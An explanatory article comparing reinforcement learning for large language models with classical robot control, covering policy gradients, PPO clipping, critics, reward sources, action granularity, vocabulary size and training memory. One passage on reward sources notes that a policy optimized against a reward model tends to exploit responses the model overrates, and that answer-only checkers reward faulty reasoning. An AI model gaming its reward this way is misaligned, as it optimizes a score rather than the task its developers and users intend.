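# Why reinforcement learning for large language models differs from classical control

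## Reinforcement learning, and how text generation fits it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Researchers developed most of its algorithms on board games, video games and simulated robots. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and reinforcement learning comes later in training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that its inventors had tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

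Reinforcement learning for language models uses almost the same equations as classical control, but the terms in them describe different things. It helps to go through the terms for a robot first, and then for text.

### The basic terms, for a robot that runs

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, seen from the side, and a standard test for control algorithms. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes the task on its *Half Cheetah* documentation page. The *state* that the learner receives consists of 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints, and the speeds of the moving parts. An *action* is a set of six torques, each between −1 and 1, on the thighs, shins and feet. After each action, the simulator advances 0.05 seconds and returns a *reward*, which is the forward speed minus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared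 torques. Each complete attempt, called a *rollout*, starts from a slightly random posture and lasts 1,000 actions, or 50 simulated seconds. The number of actions in a rollout is its *horizon*.

The *policy* is the function that turns a state into probabilities over actions. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, used a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network takes in the 17 readings and outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque. The torque applied at each joint is then drawn at random from its curve. Such a network has about 5,700 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

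The remaining terms all concern future reward. The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards from there on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the return to expect from it if the current policy carries on. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$: how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Suppose the runner is in mid-stride with 800 points of reward to expect, and one particular set of torques would make it stumble and bring the expectation down to 750. Those torques have an advantage of −50. All these quantities belong to a policy as much as to a state, since the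 same posture is worth little under a policy that cannot run.

### The same terms, for a mathematics problem

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard reinforcement learning setup for a language model that answers competition problems. The state is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, called the *prefix*. An action is the next token, chosen from a fixed vocabulary, which has 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3. The policy is the language model itself, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token. A rollout is one full answer. It ends when the model emits a special end token or reaches a length limit, so the horizon varies from answer to answer. The reward is 0 after every token except the last, when it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

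The value of a prefix here is the chance that the policy, continuing from it, will reach the right answer. If 40 percent of continuations from a prefix succeed, and 70 percent succeed once the next token is added, that token's advantage is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. We can subtract the two values directly because nothing happens between choosing a token and arriving at the next prefix, so the Q-value of a token is just the value of the prefix it creates. The advantages along an answer therefore add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. For a correct answer to a problem that the policy solves 40 percent of the time, they add up to 0.6. This total is easy to estimate, but it is hard to estimate how much of it belongs to each token.

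Reinforcement learning for text generation nearly always omits discounting. In HalfCheetah, a discount factor of 0.99 gives weight mainly to rewards from the next hundred actions, about five seconds of running, which is enough to judge a stride. With the same factor, a 1,000-token answer that earns a reward of 1 at the end is worth about 0.00004 at the first token. Trainers therefore set $\gamma = 1$. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) also notes that the reward scores the response as a whole, and sees no principled reason to count its early tokens for less. Yang and colleagues point out that a factor slightly below 1 would favour shorter answers, but hardly anyone has explored this use.

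### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise $J(\theta)$, the average total reward of a rollout, by making small changes to the policy's parameters $\theta$. This is difficult because the parameters affect the reward only through the choice of actions, which are randomly sampled. Trainers solve this by using the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This lets them write the gradient of the average reward as another average, which they can estimate by running the policy many times.

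The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the probability of the starting state, of each action, and of each transition to the next state. Its logarithm is a sum. Only the action terms in that sum contain $\theta$, so the starting state and the behaviour of the environment drop out, and the learner never needs to know how the simulator works. An action also cannot change rewards that came before it, so each action needs to answer only for the return that follows. What remains, without discounting, is

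$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely. The bracket gives the size and sign of the move.

The term $b(s_t)$ is the *baseline*, a reference reward that trainers subtract to reduce noise. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient estimate, which Lambert proves line by line in *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies the textbook. For a fixed state, the proof averages $b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the actions, weighting each by its probability. By the same identity, a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability, so the average is $b(s)$ times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient, and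 therefore the average, is zero. The only requirement is that the baseline does not depend on which action the policy drew.

A toy example shows how a baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. A policy with one parameter picks between two options with equal probability. One option has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a single trial gives an estimate of 0.5 if the policy picks the rewarded option and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 as a baseline makes the estimate exactly 0.25 in every trial.

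Subtracting a baseline is not guaranteed to reduce noise, though it is guaranteed not to add bias. If the policy already picks the good option 80 percent of the time, the true gradient is 0.16, and single trials without a baseline give 0.2 or 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.8 spreads these values out to 0.04 and 0.64. Lambert lists the advantage as the weight with the lowest possible variance, but this is better read as a rule of thumb than as a theorem.

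### PPO's clipped objective

The formula holds for rollouts that come from the current policy, so strictly a batch of rollouts is good for one update. Rollouts are expensive, and PPO exists to get several updates out of each batch. It weights every action by a ratio, the action's probability under the policy now divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and it limits what an update can gain by moving that ratio:

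$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model produced it. If its advantage is positive, updates raise its probability until it reaches 0.12, where the objective becomes flat and the token stops contributing to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, updates lower the probability, and the token's contribution stops at 0.08. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if the advantage is positive but the probability has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and its gradient pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes only the token's own contribution,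 so updates from other tokens can still move its probability past the limit.

Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. Penalties on the distance between the old and new policy averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the policy ended up far worse than a random one on HalfCheetah. Clipping has less effect in language-model training. Trainers commonly take between one and four steps per batch, according to Lambert, and every ratio is exactly 1 on the first step, so PPO's update there is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

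### Where the advantage comes from

PPO needs an advantage for every action, and algorithms differ mostly in how they get one. The plainest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, uses the return that the rollout actually earned and subtracts something simple, such as the average reward of the batch. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the value of each state, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that follow. The prediction then serves as the baseline. A critic also makes it possible to *bootstrap*, that is, to use the critic's prediction for the next state in place of the rewards still to come:

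$$A_t \approx r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This cuts the noise from everything that happens later in the rollout, at the price of building the critic's errors into the update.

PPO in its original form is an actor-critic method. The critic can be another tiny network for HalfCheetah, but for a language model it is usually a second language model with an output layer that gives a single number, so it needs far more memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of several rollouts of the same prompt.

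Value-based methods learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one, rather than training a separate policy. Deep Q-Networks learned to play Atari games this way. Yang and colleagues sorted the language-model literature by these classical categories and found critic-free policy gradients throughout, but almost no value-based methods.

### Where the reward comes from

HalfCheetah's reward is a line of arithmetic in the simulator. For text, trainers have to build a reward, mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or a model used in their place) compare pairs of responses, and trainers fit a *reward model* to give the preferred response the higher score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable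 rewards, a program scores the response by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running tests on its code.

The choice between a reward model and a checker affects how hard training can push the policy toward higher reward. A reward model is an approximation, and a policy trained to maximize its score tends to find responses that it overrates. Trainers guard against this with a frozen copy of the starting model. At each token, they subtract a penalty proportional to the gap between the log-probabilities that the policy and the frozen copy give to that token, which keeps the policy near its starting point. With the penalty included, every token has a small reward of its own, and only the task reward comes at the end. A checker leaves less to exploit, and as Lambert notes in the lecture, trainers who use one often weaken the penalty or remove it. Still, a checker that reads only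 the final answer gives full marks to a faulty derivation that reaches the right number, and Yang and colleagues warn of models that are right for the wrong reasons.

### The two settings side by side

The table compares HalfCheetah with a language model on mathematics problems. The network sizes come from Schulman and colleagues and from Kazemnejad and colleagues.

| | HalfCheetah | Language model on a mathematics problem |
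|---|---|---|
| Network size | About 5,700 parameters | 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained model, often fine-tuned on worked answers |
| Action | Six continuous torques | One token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 |
| Horizon | 1,000 actions, fixed | Varies with the answer; 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens for some reasoning models |
| Task reward | After every action | Once, at the end |
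| Discounting | Usually $\gamma$ below 1 | Nearly always $\gamma = 1$ |
| Random transitions | No; only the starting posture is random | No |
| Copying and resuming a state | Possible in the simulator, but the standard interface only restarts | Possible by feeding the prefix back in |

The last two rows may surprise readers who know the literature. Adding a token to a prefix has exactly one possible result, the longer prefix, and Yang and colleagues call this determinism a key distinction from typical reinforcement learning. It distinguishes text generation from a card game or a physical robot, but not from HalfCheetah, which runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. The developers' guide, MuJoCo's *Simulation*, states that its simulations are deterministic. Minari's *medium v0*, the page for a public dataset of HalfCheetah rollouts, lists the environment's "nondeterministic" setting as false. Once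 a rollout has begun, all the randomness in both text generation and HalfCheetah comes from the policy's sampling of actions.

A programmer can also copy MuJoCo's state into a second simulation, and the two will then produce identical results. The copy has to include some values left over from the engine's last calculation, because without them tiny differences can grow until the two runs diverge. Kazemnejad and colleagues observe that environments which allow a restart from the middle of a run are rare in typical reinforcement learning, and that Gym, the usual interface to such tasks, reflects this by allowing resets only to the starting state. Text needs no special interface, because the prefix is the complete state and any program that can prompt the model can resume from it.

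Some methods make use of the ability to restart generation from a partial answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate the value of a partial answer without a critic by feeding it back to the model, sampling several continuations and taking the fraction that end correctly. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model locates a faulty step in its own answer, returns to it and tries several alternatives from there. Models trained this way outperformed models trained with GRPO.

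### What tools and users change

All this applies to a model that writes alone. An agent, a language model that also calls tools or talks with a user, gets text back that it did not write and cannot fully predict. A search engine may return different pages on different days, and a user may answer a question in many ways. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes transitions as deterministic when the model generates a token and random when it calls a tool.

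The state also includes more than the prefix. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models agent training as a partially observed process, in which the policy receives observations of the world but not its full state. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) divides the state into the environment, the interaction history, and the task prompt. For a coding agent, the environment includes every file and installed package on the machine, most of which never appear in the text.

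The policy gradient still works after both changes. Transition probabilities drop out of the derivation whether or not the transitions are random, and the sum runs over only the tokens that the model itself produced. The simple rule for advantages no longer holds, however, because the Q-value of a tool call is an average over everything the tool might return. The change in value after one particular reply therefore reflects both the merit of the call and luck.

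Resuming an attempt from the middle also gets harder. If an agent has installed a package and edited four files, its transcript describes changes that a fresh machine doesn't have. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by running each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saving the whole disk after every turn, together with the matching text. It forbids background processes so that everything needed to resume is on the disk. When training a 27-billion-parameter model on long coding tasks, branching from these saved points beat standard GRPO by an average of 13.9 points across three benchmarks and cut the time per training step by 39.5 percent. Some of that gain probably comes from the choice of branch points, since the method also uses feedback from failed tests to decide where to resume.

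For agents that operate a web browser, a checkpoint must save more than the disk, because much of their state is in the memory of running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes checkpoints that also capture this memory, including the browser's. The restored copies may still behave differently from one another when they depend on events with their own timing or on outside services, such as websites, which a trainer cannot copy along with the agent's machine.

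## What counts as an action: tokens, turns and whole responses

A language model generates one token at a time, but a trainer can treat a token, a *turn* or a whole response as a single action. A turn is everything an agent writes between one reply from its environment and the next. The table shows the horizon under each choice for a model that has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens in ten turns of 100.

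| Action | Horizon | Possible actions at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1,000 | 128,000 |
| One turn | 10 | About $10^{511}$ |
| The whole response | 1 | About $10^{5107}$ |

All three rows describe the same set of about $10^{5107}$ possible texts, if we hold the environment's replies fixed and count only texts of exactly this length. Coarser actions shorten the horizon but increase the number of choices at each step, so the total stays the same. When a model answers in a single turn without tools, the turn is the whole response.

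### When the choice changes the training

Redefining the action does not change the model, which still writes token by token. Often it does not change the update either. As in the derivation of the policy gradient, the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the reward comes only at the end, without discounting, and the baseline depends only on the prompt. A trainer who treats the whole response as one action multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the reward minus the baseline. A trainer who treats each token as an action multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by that same number and adds the results. The two updates are identical because the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

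In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the whole response is a better unit of action than the token for learning from human feedback. Because transitions are deterministic and there is no real reward until the end, the problem reduces to a single decision, known as a *bandit* problem. The simpler methods they built on this view outperformed PPO.

An older experiment suggests that treating tokens separately can help. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes training GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.95 gives early tokens less credit for the final reward. With PPO, this reduced perplexity, a language model's measure of how unnatural the text is, from 41.0 to 33.8. The sentiment score also fell from 0.65 to 0.60, so part of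 the gain may come from weaker optimization of the reward.

The definition of an action also affects PPO's probability ratio. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 0.1 percent more likely, every token's ratio is 1.001, well below the usual limit of 1.2, but the response's ratio is about 2.7. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objectives for both levels and notes that trainers can take the geometric mean of the token ratios to keep the result stable. In this example, the geometric mean is 1.001. Using this mean with GRPO's advantages gives Group Sequence Policy Optimization.

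### The argument that the space is too large

Many researchers have seen the number of possible texts as a reason to expect reinforcement learning to fail on language. The argument needs four premises:

1. A learner finds out how good an action is only by trying it.
2. There are too many sequences to try. A training run that samples a billion responses covers $10^9$ of $10^{5107}$.
3. Trying one sequence reveals little about the others.
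4. The policy spreads its attempts so widely that it rarely meets a good sequence by chance.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) explain that supervised learning gives the model feedback on every token in the vocabulary at once, because it identifies the right one, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample a token to assess it. They point out that reinforcement learning has done best where actions are few, as in Atari games, or continuous with few dimensions, as on simulated robots.

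They tested the argument on translation from four languages into English. For each language they trained one model with an ordinary target vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens and one with only 1,000, and then applied reinforcement learning to both. The reward was BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. Reinforcement learning added 1.2 BLEU points on average with the small vocabulary and 0.3 with the ordinary one.

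This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the small-vocabulary models started 1.4 to 3.2 points behind, which gave them more room to improve, and they still finished behind in all four languages. A small vocabulary also splits words into more pieces, which lengthens the horizon.

### Why robots cope with infinitely many actions

The first two premises are true, but they are just as true of HalfCheetah, where small networks learn to run from scratch. HalfCheetah has infinitely many actions. Even if each of its six torques could take only ten settings, there would be a million actions per step and $10^{6000}$ sequences in a rollout of 1,000 steps, which is more than the number of texts.

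They can do so because neighbouring torques have similar effects. If a torque of 0.50 on one joint improves the stride, then 0.51 almost certainly does too. Because the policy draws each torque from a bell curve, one good sample also raises the probability of nearby torques. Tokens have no such order. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be a Turkish suffix and a bracket, and replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

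Tokens are related inside the network, however. Its last layer holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *output embedding*, and scores each token by how well its embedding matches the network's internal state. An update that makes one token more likely moves the internal state towards that token's embedding, which also raises the scores of tokens with similar embeddings.

Yehudai and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulated task with many copies of each action. A network learned faster when all copies of an action started with identical embeddings than when the embeddings started out random, even though the identical embeddings gave no information about which actions would earn a reward. In translation, starting from the embeddings of BERT, a pretrained language model, improved the results of reinforcement learning by 1.5 BLEU points on average. Trying one sequence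 therefore gives some information about others, although similarity between tokens predicts similar outcomes less reliably than distance between torques does.

### How far pretraining narrows the choice

A pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, whereas an untrained network spreads it widely. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, after fine-tuning on dialogue. From the second token of a response onwards, the most likely token held about 60 percent of the probability at each step, and the top 16 held about 90 percent. They point out that the evidence for policy gradients failing on language came from models with random or weak starting points.

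A short calculation supports them. In the policy gradient, each sampled token pushes on the scores that the network gives to all tokens. Before the reward comes in, the squared size of this push averages

$$1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$$

For ten equally likely tokens this is 0.9, and for 128,000 it is 0.99999, so a larger vocabulary adds almost no noise in itself. If one token holds 60 percent of the probability, the figure is at most 0.64, and if one holds 95 percent, it is below 0.1, so updates are less noisy when the policy is concentrated. The main problem with a large vocabulary is that a policy that spreads its choices evenly over 128,000 tokens has only one chance in 128,000 of picking a particular token.

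Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing over whole outputs. They start from *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible actions, and define the *branching factor* as

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the total entropy of outputs of $N$ tokens. $B$ is the number of equally likely options per step that would give the same entropy. A choice among 12 equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 12. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.5 and 4.5 percent has a branching factor of about 1.2.

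One study compared base models from the Llama family with their aligned versions, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Alignment reduced the branching factor at the start of the output by up to a factor of ten, from about 12 to 1.2. Over whole outputs, it usually reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The branching factor tended to fall as the output went on in both kinds of model.

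Alignment made less difference on exam questions in science and mathematics, which are closer to the problems that reasoning models train on. Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 before alignment and 1.28 after it, and all six models compared had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. Pretraining and the worked examples in the prompt had already narrowed the choice of tokens on these questions more than alignment did.

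Unexpected text widens the model's choice again. When the researchers replaced the model's own prefix with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined as the model continued. Environment feedback that disrupted the model's plan also raised it, though less in heavily aligned models. An agent that has just received a surprising tool result therefore has more options than a model in the middle of a long answer.

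### Is what remains still too large?

Even with 1.2 options per step, there are $1.2^{1000}$, or about $10^{79}$, sequences of 1,000 tokens. Whole answers to exam questions have 1.23 to 1.35 options per step, which gives between $10^{90}$ and $10^{130}$ sequences. These counts are too low because Yang, Li and Holtzman discarded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 10 percent of the probability, before calculating the entropy. In Ahmadian and colleagues' measurement, 10 percent of the probability lies outside the top 16 tokens. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 100 tokens from outside that group.

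Reinforcement learning doesn't need to try all $10^{79}$ sequences, because many of them differ only in wording and a checker gives full marks to every one that ends with the right answer. If a model solves a problem 40 percent of the time, it will find a correct answer within a few attempts whether there are $10^{79}$ possible sequences or $10^{5107}$. The number that matters is *coverage*, the probability that the base model assigns to good responses.

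A large vocabulary still makes learning harder when coverage is low, meaning that the policy rarely samples the tokens it needs. If a solution depends on a token with a probability of one in 10,000, the policy will choose it about once in every 10,000 visits to that prefix, and a narrow distribution makes such tokens even rarer. An earlier study of translation found that reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already fairly likely, which prompted the work by Yehudai and colleagues. Getting a policy to try unlikely tokens is an exploration problem, and shrinking the vocabulary can solve it only if the right tokens remain.

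### Why a large vocabulary upsets PPO's clipping

A large vocabulary causes a separate problem because PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, while one that starts at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, a gain 800 times as large.

The theory behind PPO limits the *total variation distance* between the old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. This equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy, where $\rho_t$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule's failure to the fact that PPO checks $|\rho_t - 1|$ only for the one token the policy drew.

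A token's probability ratio can be a badly misleading measure of how much the policy has changed when the vocabulary has many rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1 percent of the total probability has moved. PPO doesn't clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, where the ratio is 0.81, even though 19 percent has moved.

Numerical differences make this worse. Training systems often use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with the same parameters. The ratio can therefore differ from 1 before any update, and it varies widely for rare tokens.

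Qi and colleagues' alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits the change in the distribution instead. Its simplest version looks at the absolute change in the sampled token's probability:

$$|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)| \le \delta$$

If $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the token at 0.001 may rise to 0.101 and the token at 0.8 to 0.9. A token that starts below 0.1 may fall to zero. Like PPO, DPPO never blocks an update that moves a token back towards its old probability. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) shows that DPPO's rule is PPO's formula with the limit $\epsilon$ divided by the token's old probability. A more elaborate version of DPPO, which also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, performed about the same as the simple one.

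Two experiments by Qi and colleagues examine the two faults of ratio clipping separately. To test whether clipping slows learning, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain, and removing only the lower one gave a fast start followed by a decline, as the policy's entropy collapsed.

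An experiment on the causes of unstable training used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound algorithm should score close to 100 percent. Policy gradients without any limit collapsed. Blocking only the updates that had cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring answer by more than 0.5 prevented the collapse, even though these never made up more than about 0.5 percent of all updates. DPPO remained stable and scored almost 100 percent. Qi, Zhou and Lee later ran the same test with a critic and no bootstrapping, and again PPO collapsed while DPPO did not.

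These results seem to conflict with those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss and that removing it did no harm. But Ahmadian and colleagues trained on short dialogues and summaries, with two gradient steps per batch and at most a few hundred steps in most runs. Qi and colleagues trained reasoning models, where small mismatches between the two programs had time to build up. Clipping may therefore be essential in a long run on mathematics even if a short run of preference training can do without it.

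DPPO's rule is not settled either. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rule applies the same threshold at every position in a response. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions DPPO's test of direction, which still relies on the sampled token's ratio, and derives a replacement from the change in the whole distribution.

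### Masking unlikely tokens

Trainers can also shrink the action space directly. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* proposed that the size of this space was a core cause of unstable training, and introduced Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO) as a remedy. NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and periodically updates it. At each step, NLPO uses the copy's probabilities to find the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$, and the policy may sample only from that set.

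NLPO's gains over PPO were modest. On film reviews, NLPO with $p = 0.9$ had a sentiment score of 0.611, against 0.602 for PPO, which has no mask. Tighter masks did worse, scoring 0.588 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.579 at $p = 0.1$. PPO was slightly ahead, by 0.626 to 0.620, when training began from a model fine-tuned on positive reviews, but NLPO generally did better across the study's seven tasks.

The paper also warns that a mask from a model with little knowledge of the task will remove the wrong actions. This is a serious limit on the method, because the policy can never sample a masked token and so can never learn that it was useful. Where a pretrained model already gives 90 percent of its probability to 16 tokens, a mask removes little that the policy would have sampled.

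Rule-based masks avoid this difficulty. In their survey, Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe systems that block any token that would break the grammar of a programming language or name a tool that doesn't exist. Such a mask removes only tokens that are certain to be wrong, but it works only where someone can write the rules.

### Turns as actions

The case for a coarser action is strongest for agents, because their environment responds to whole turns. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), each turn contains reasoning and a separate block with the action that the environment carries out. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the action may be one of only four moves, so a vast number of different 100-token turns have the same effect on the puzzle.

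Li and colleagues argue that the critic also works better with turns than with tokens. Within a turn, each new state is the old one plus a single token, but between turns the environment adds a whole block of text. A critic that predicts a value at every token has to fit both kinds of step, which they believe makes its predictions less accurate. In their method, Turn-PPO, the critic predicts one value per turn, just before the model starts to write, and the whole turn gets a single advantage. The amount of computation stays the same.

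The drawback is that a decisive token and a filler word in the same turn get equal credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine the two levels. They estimate an advantage for each turn and one for each token, and subtract from each token's advantage the average for its turn:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{token}}_k}\right)$$

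Here $k$ indexes the turns, $j$ indexes the tokens within a turn, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the differences between tokens. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.3 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The token advantages average 0.2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the combined values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. These still average 0.3, so the token advantages affect only how the turn's credit is divided among its tokens.

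With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mixture had a higher average success rate than either level alone, both on household tasks in a text simulator and in a simulated web shop. But the error bars come from sampling each trained model repeatedly, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Learned actions

A more radical option is to replace tokens with *latent actions*, which the model learns for itself. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe two such systems, BWArea and CoLA. Both learn a small set of codes by inferring which hidden choice would explain each step of existing text. The policy then selects a code, and a second component, a language model, turns that code into tokens. During reinforcement learning, the policy therefore has far fewer options to choose from than it would with tokens.

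If each code stands for a longer stretch of behaviour, the horizon shrinks too. With 1,000 codes, each covering ten tokens, a 1,000-token text would take 100 decisions, and the number of possible sequences would fall from $10^{5107}$ to $10^{300}$. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) applies this to agents by learning codes for multi-step behaviours from records of earlier attempts. It reports a much shorter horizon and more efficient use of a fixed computing budget.

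Latent actions can also be continuous, which makes text generation more like robot control. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the model reasons by feeding vectors back into itself instead of sampled words, and part of the training smooths the space of these vectors. In a smooth space, nearby vectors have similar meanings, so a policy can learn about many actions from one attempt, as a HalfCheetah policy does with torques.

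All these methods must learn a good set of actions before reinforcement learning can benefit, and a policy cannot produce a behaviour that the set leaves out. Yang, Jiang and colleagues note that researchers have tested BWArea and CoLA only on moderately sized models.

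## The memory cost of a separate value network

PPO usually keeps four copies of the language model in memory: the policy, the critic, the frozen reference model and the frozen reward model. Wolfe's *REINFORCE* lists this first among the reasons that PPO is resource-intensive. Counting copies understates the critic's share of the memory, because a network in training takes up about eight times as much as a frozen one.

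### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training usually uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, for computation and Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, to update the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way to divide training memory among GPUs, counts the bytes as follows.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
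| Gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Second copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The second copy is necessary because most updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small updates until their sum is large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

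A frozen network needs only the first row of the table, 2 bytes per parameter, so a model that runs comfortably on one GPU may not be trainable there. The weights of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, take up 3 GB, but training it needs 24 GB before any working memory, and *ZeRO* notes that it did not fit on a GPU with 32 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the figure of 16 bytes per parameter for training.

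### A model with 7 billion parameters

Suppose all four of PPO's networks have 7 billion parameters.

| Network | Trained or frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 112 GB |
| Critic | Trained | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, reduces the total to 140 GB and the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs from four to two. If a program checks the answers and the trainer omits the penalty for moving away from the reference model, neither frozen network is needed, and the policy alone takes 112 GB. PPO would still need the critic, for a total of 224 GB. The critic accounts for 44 percent of the memory with all four networks and half without the frozen ones.

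A HalfCheetah policy with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 72,000 parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, it takes up 1.15 MB, about a hundred-thousandth of the memory for the language model. Its critic is almost the same size. Adding a critic roughly doubles the memory for trained networks in both settings, but for HalfCheetah the increase is only about a megabyte, which is too small to matter when designing a controller.

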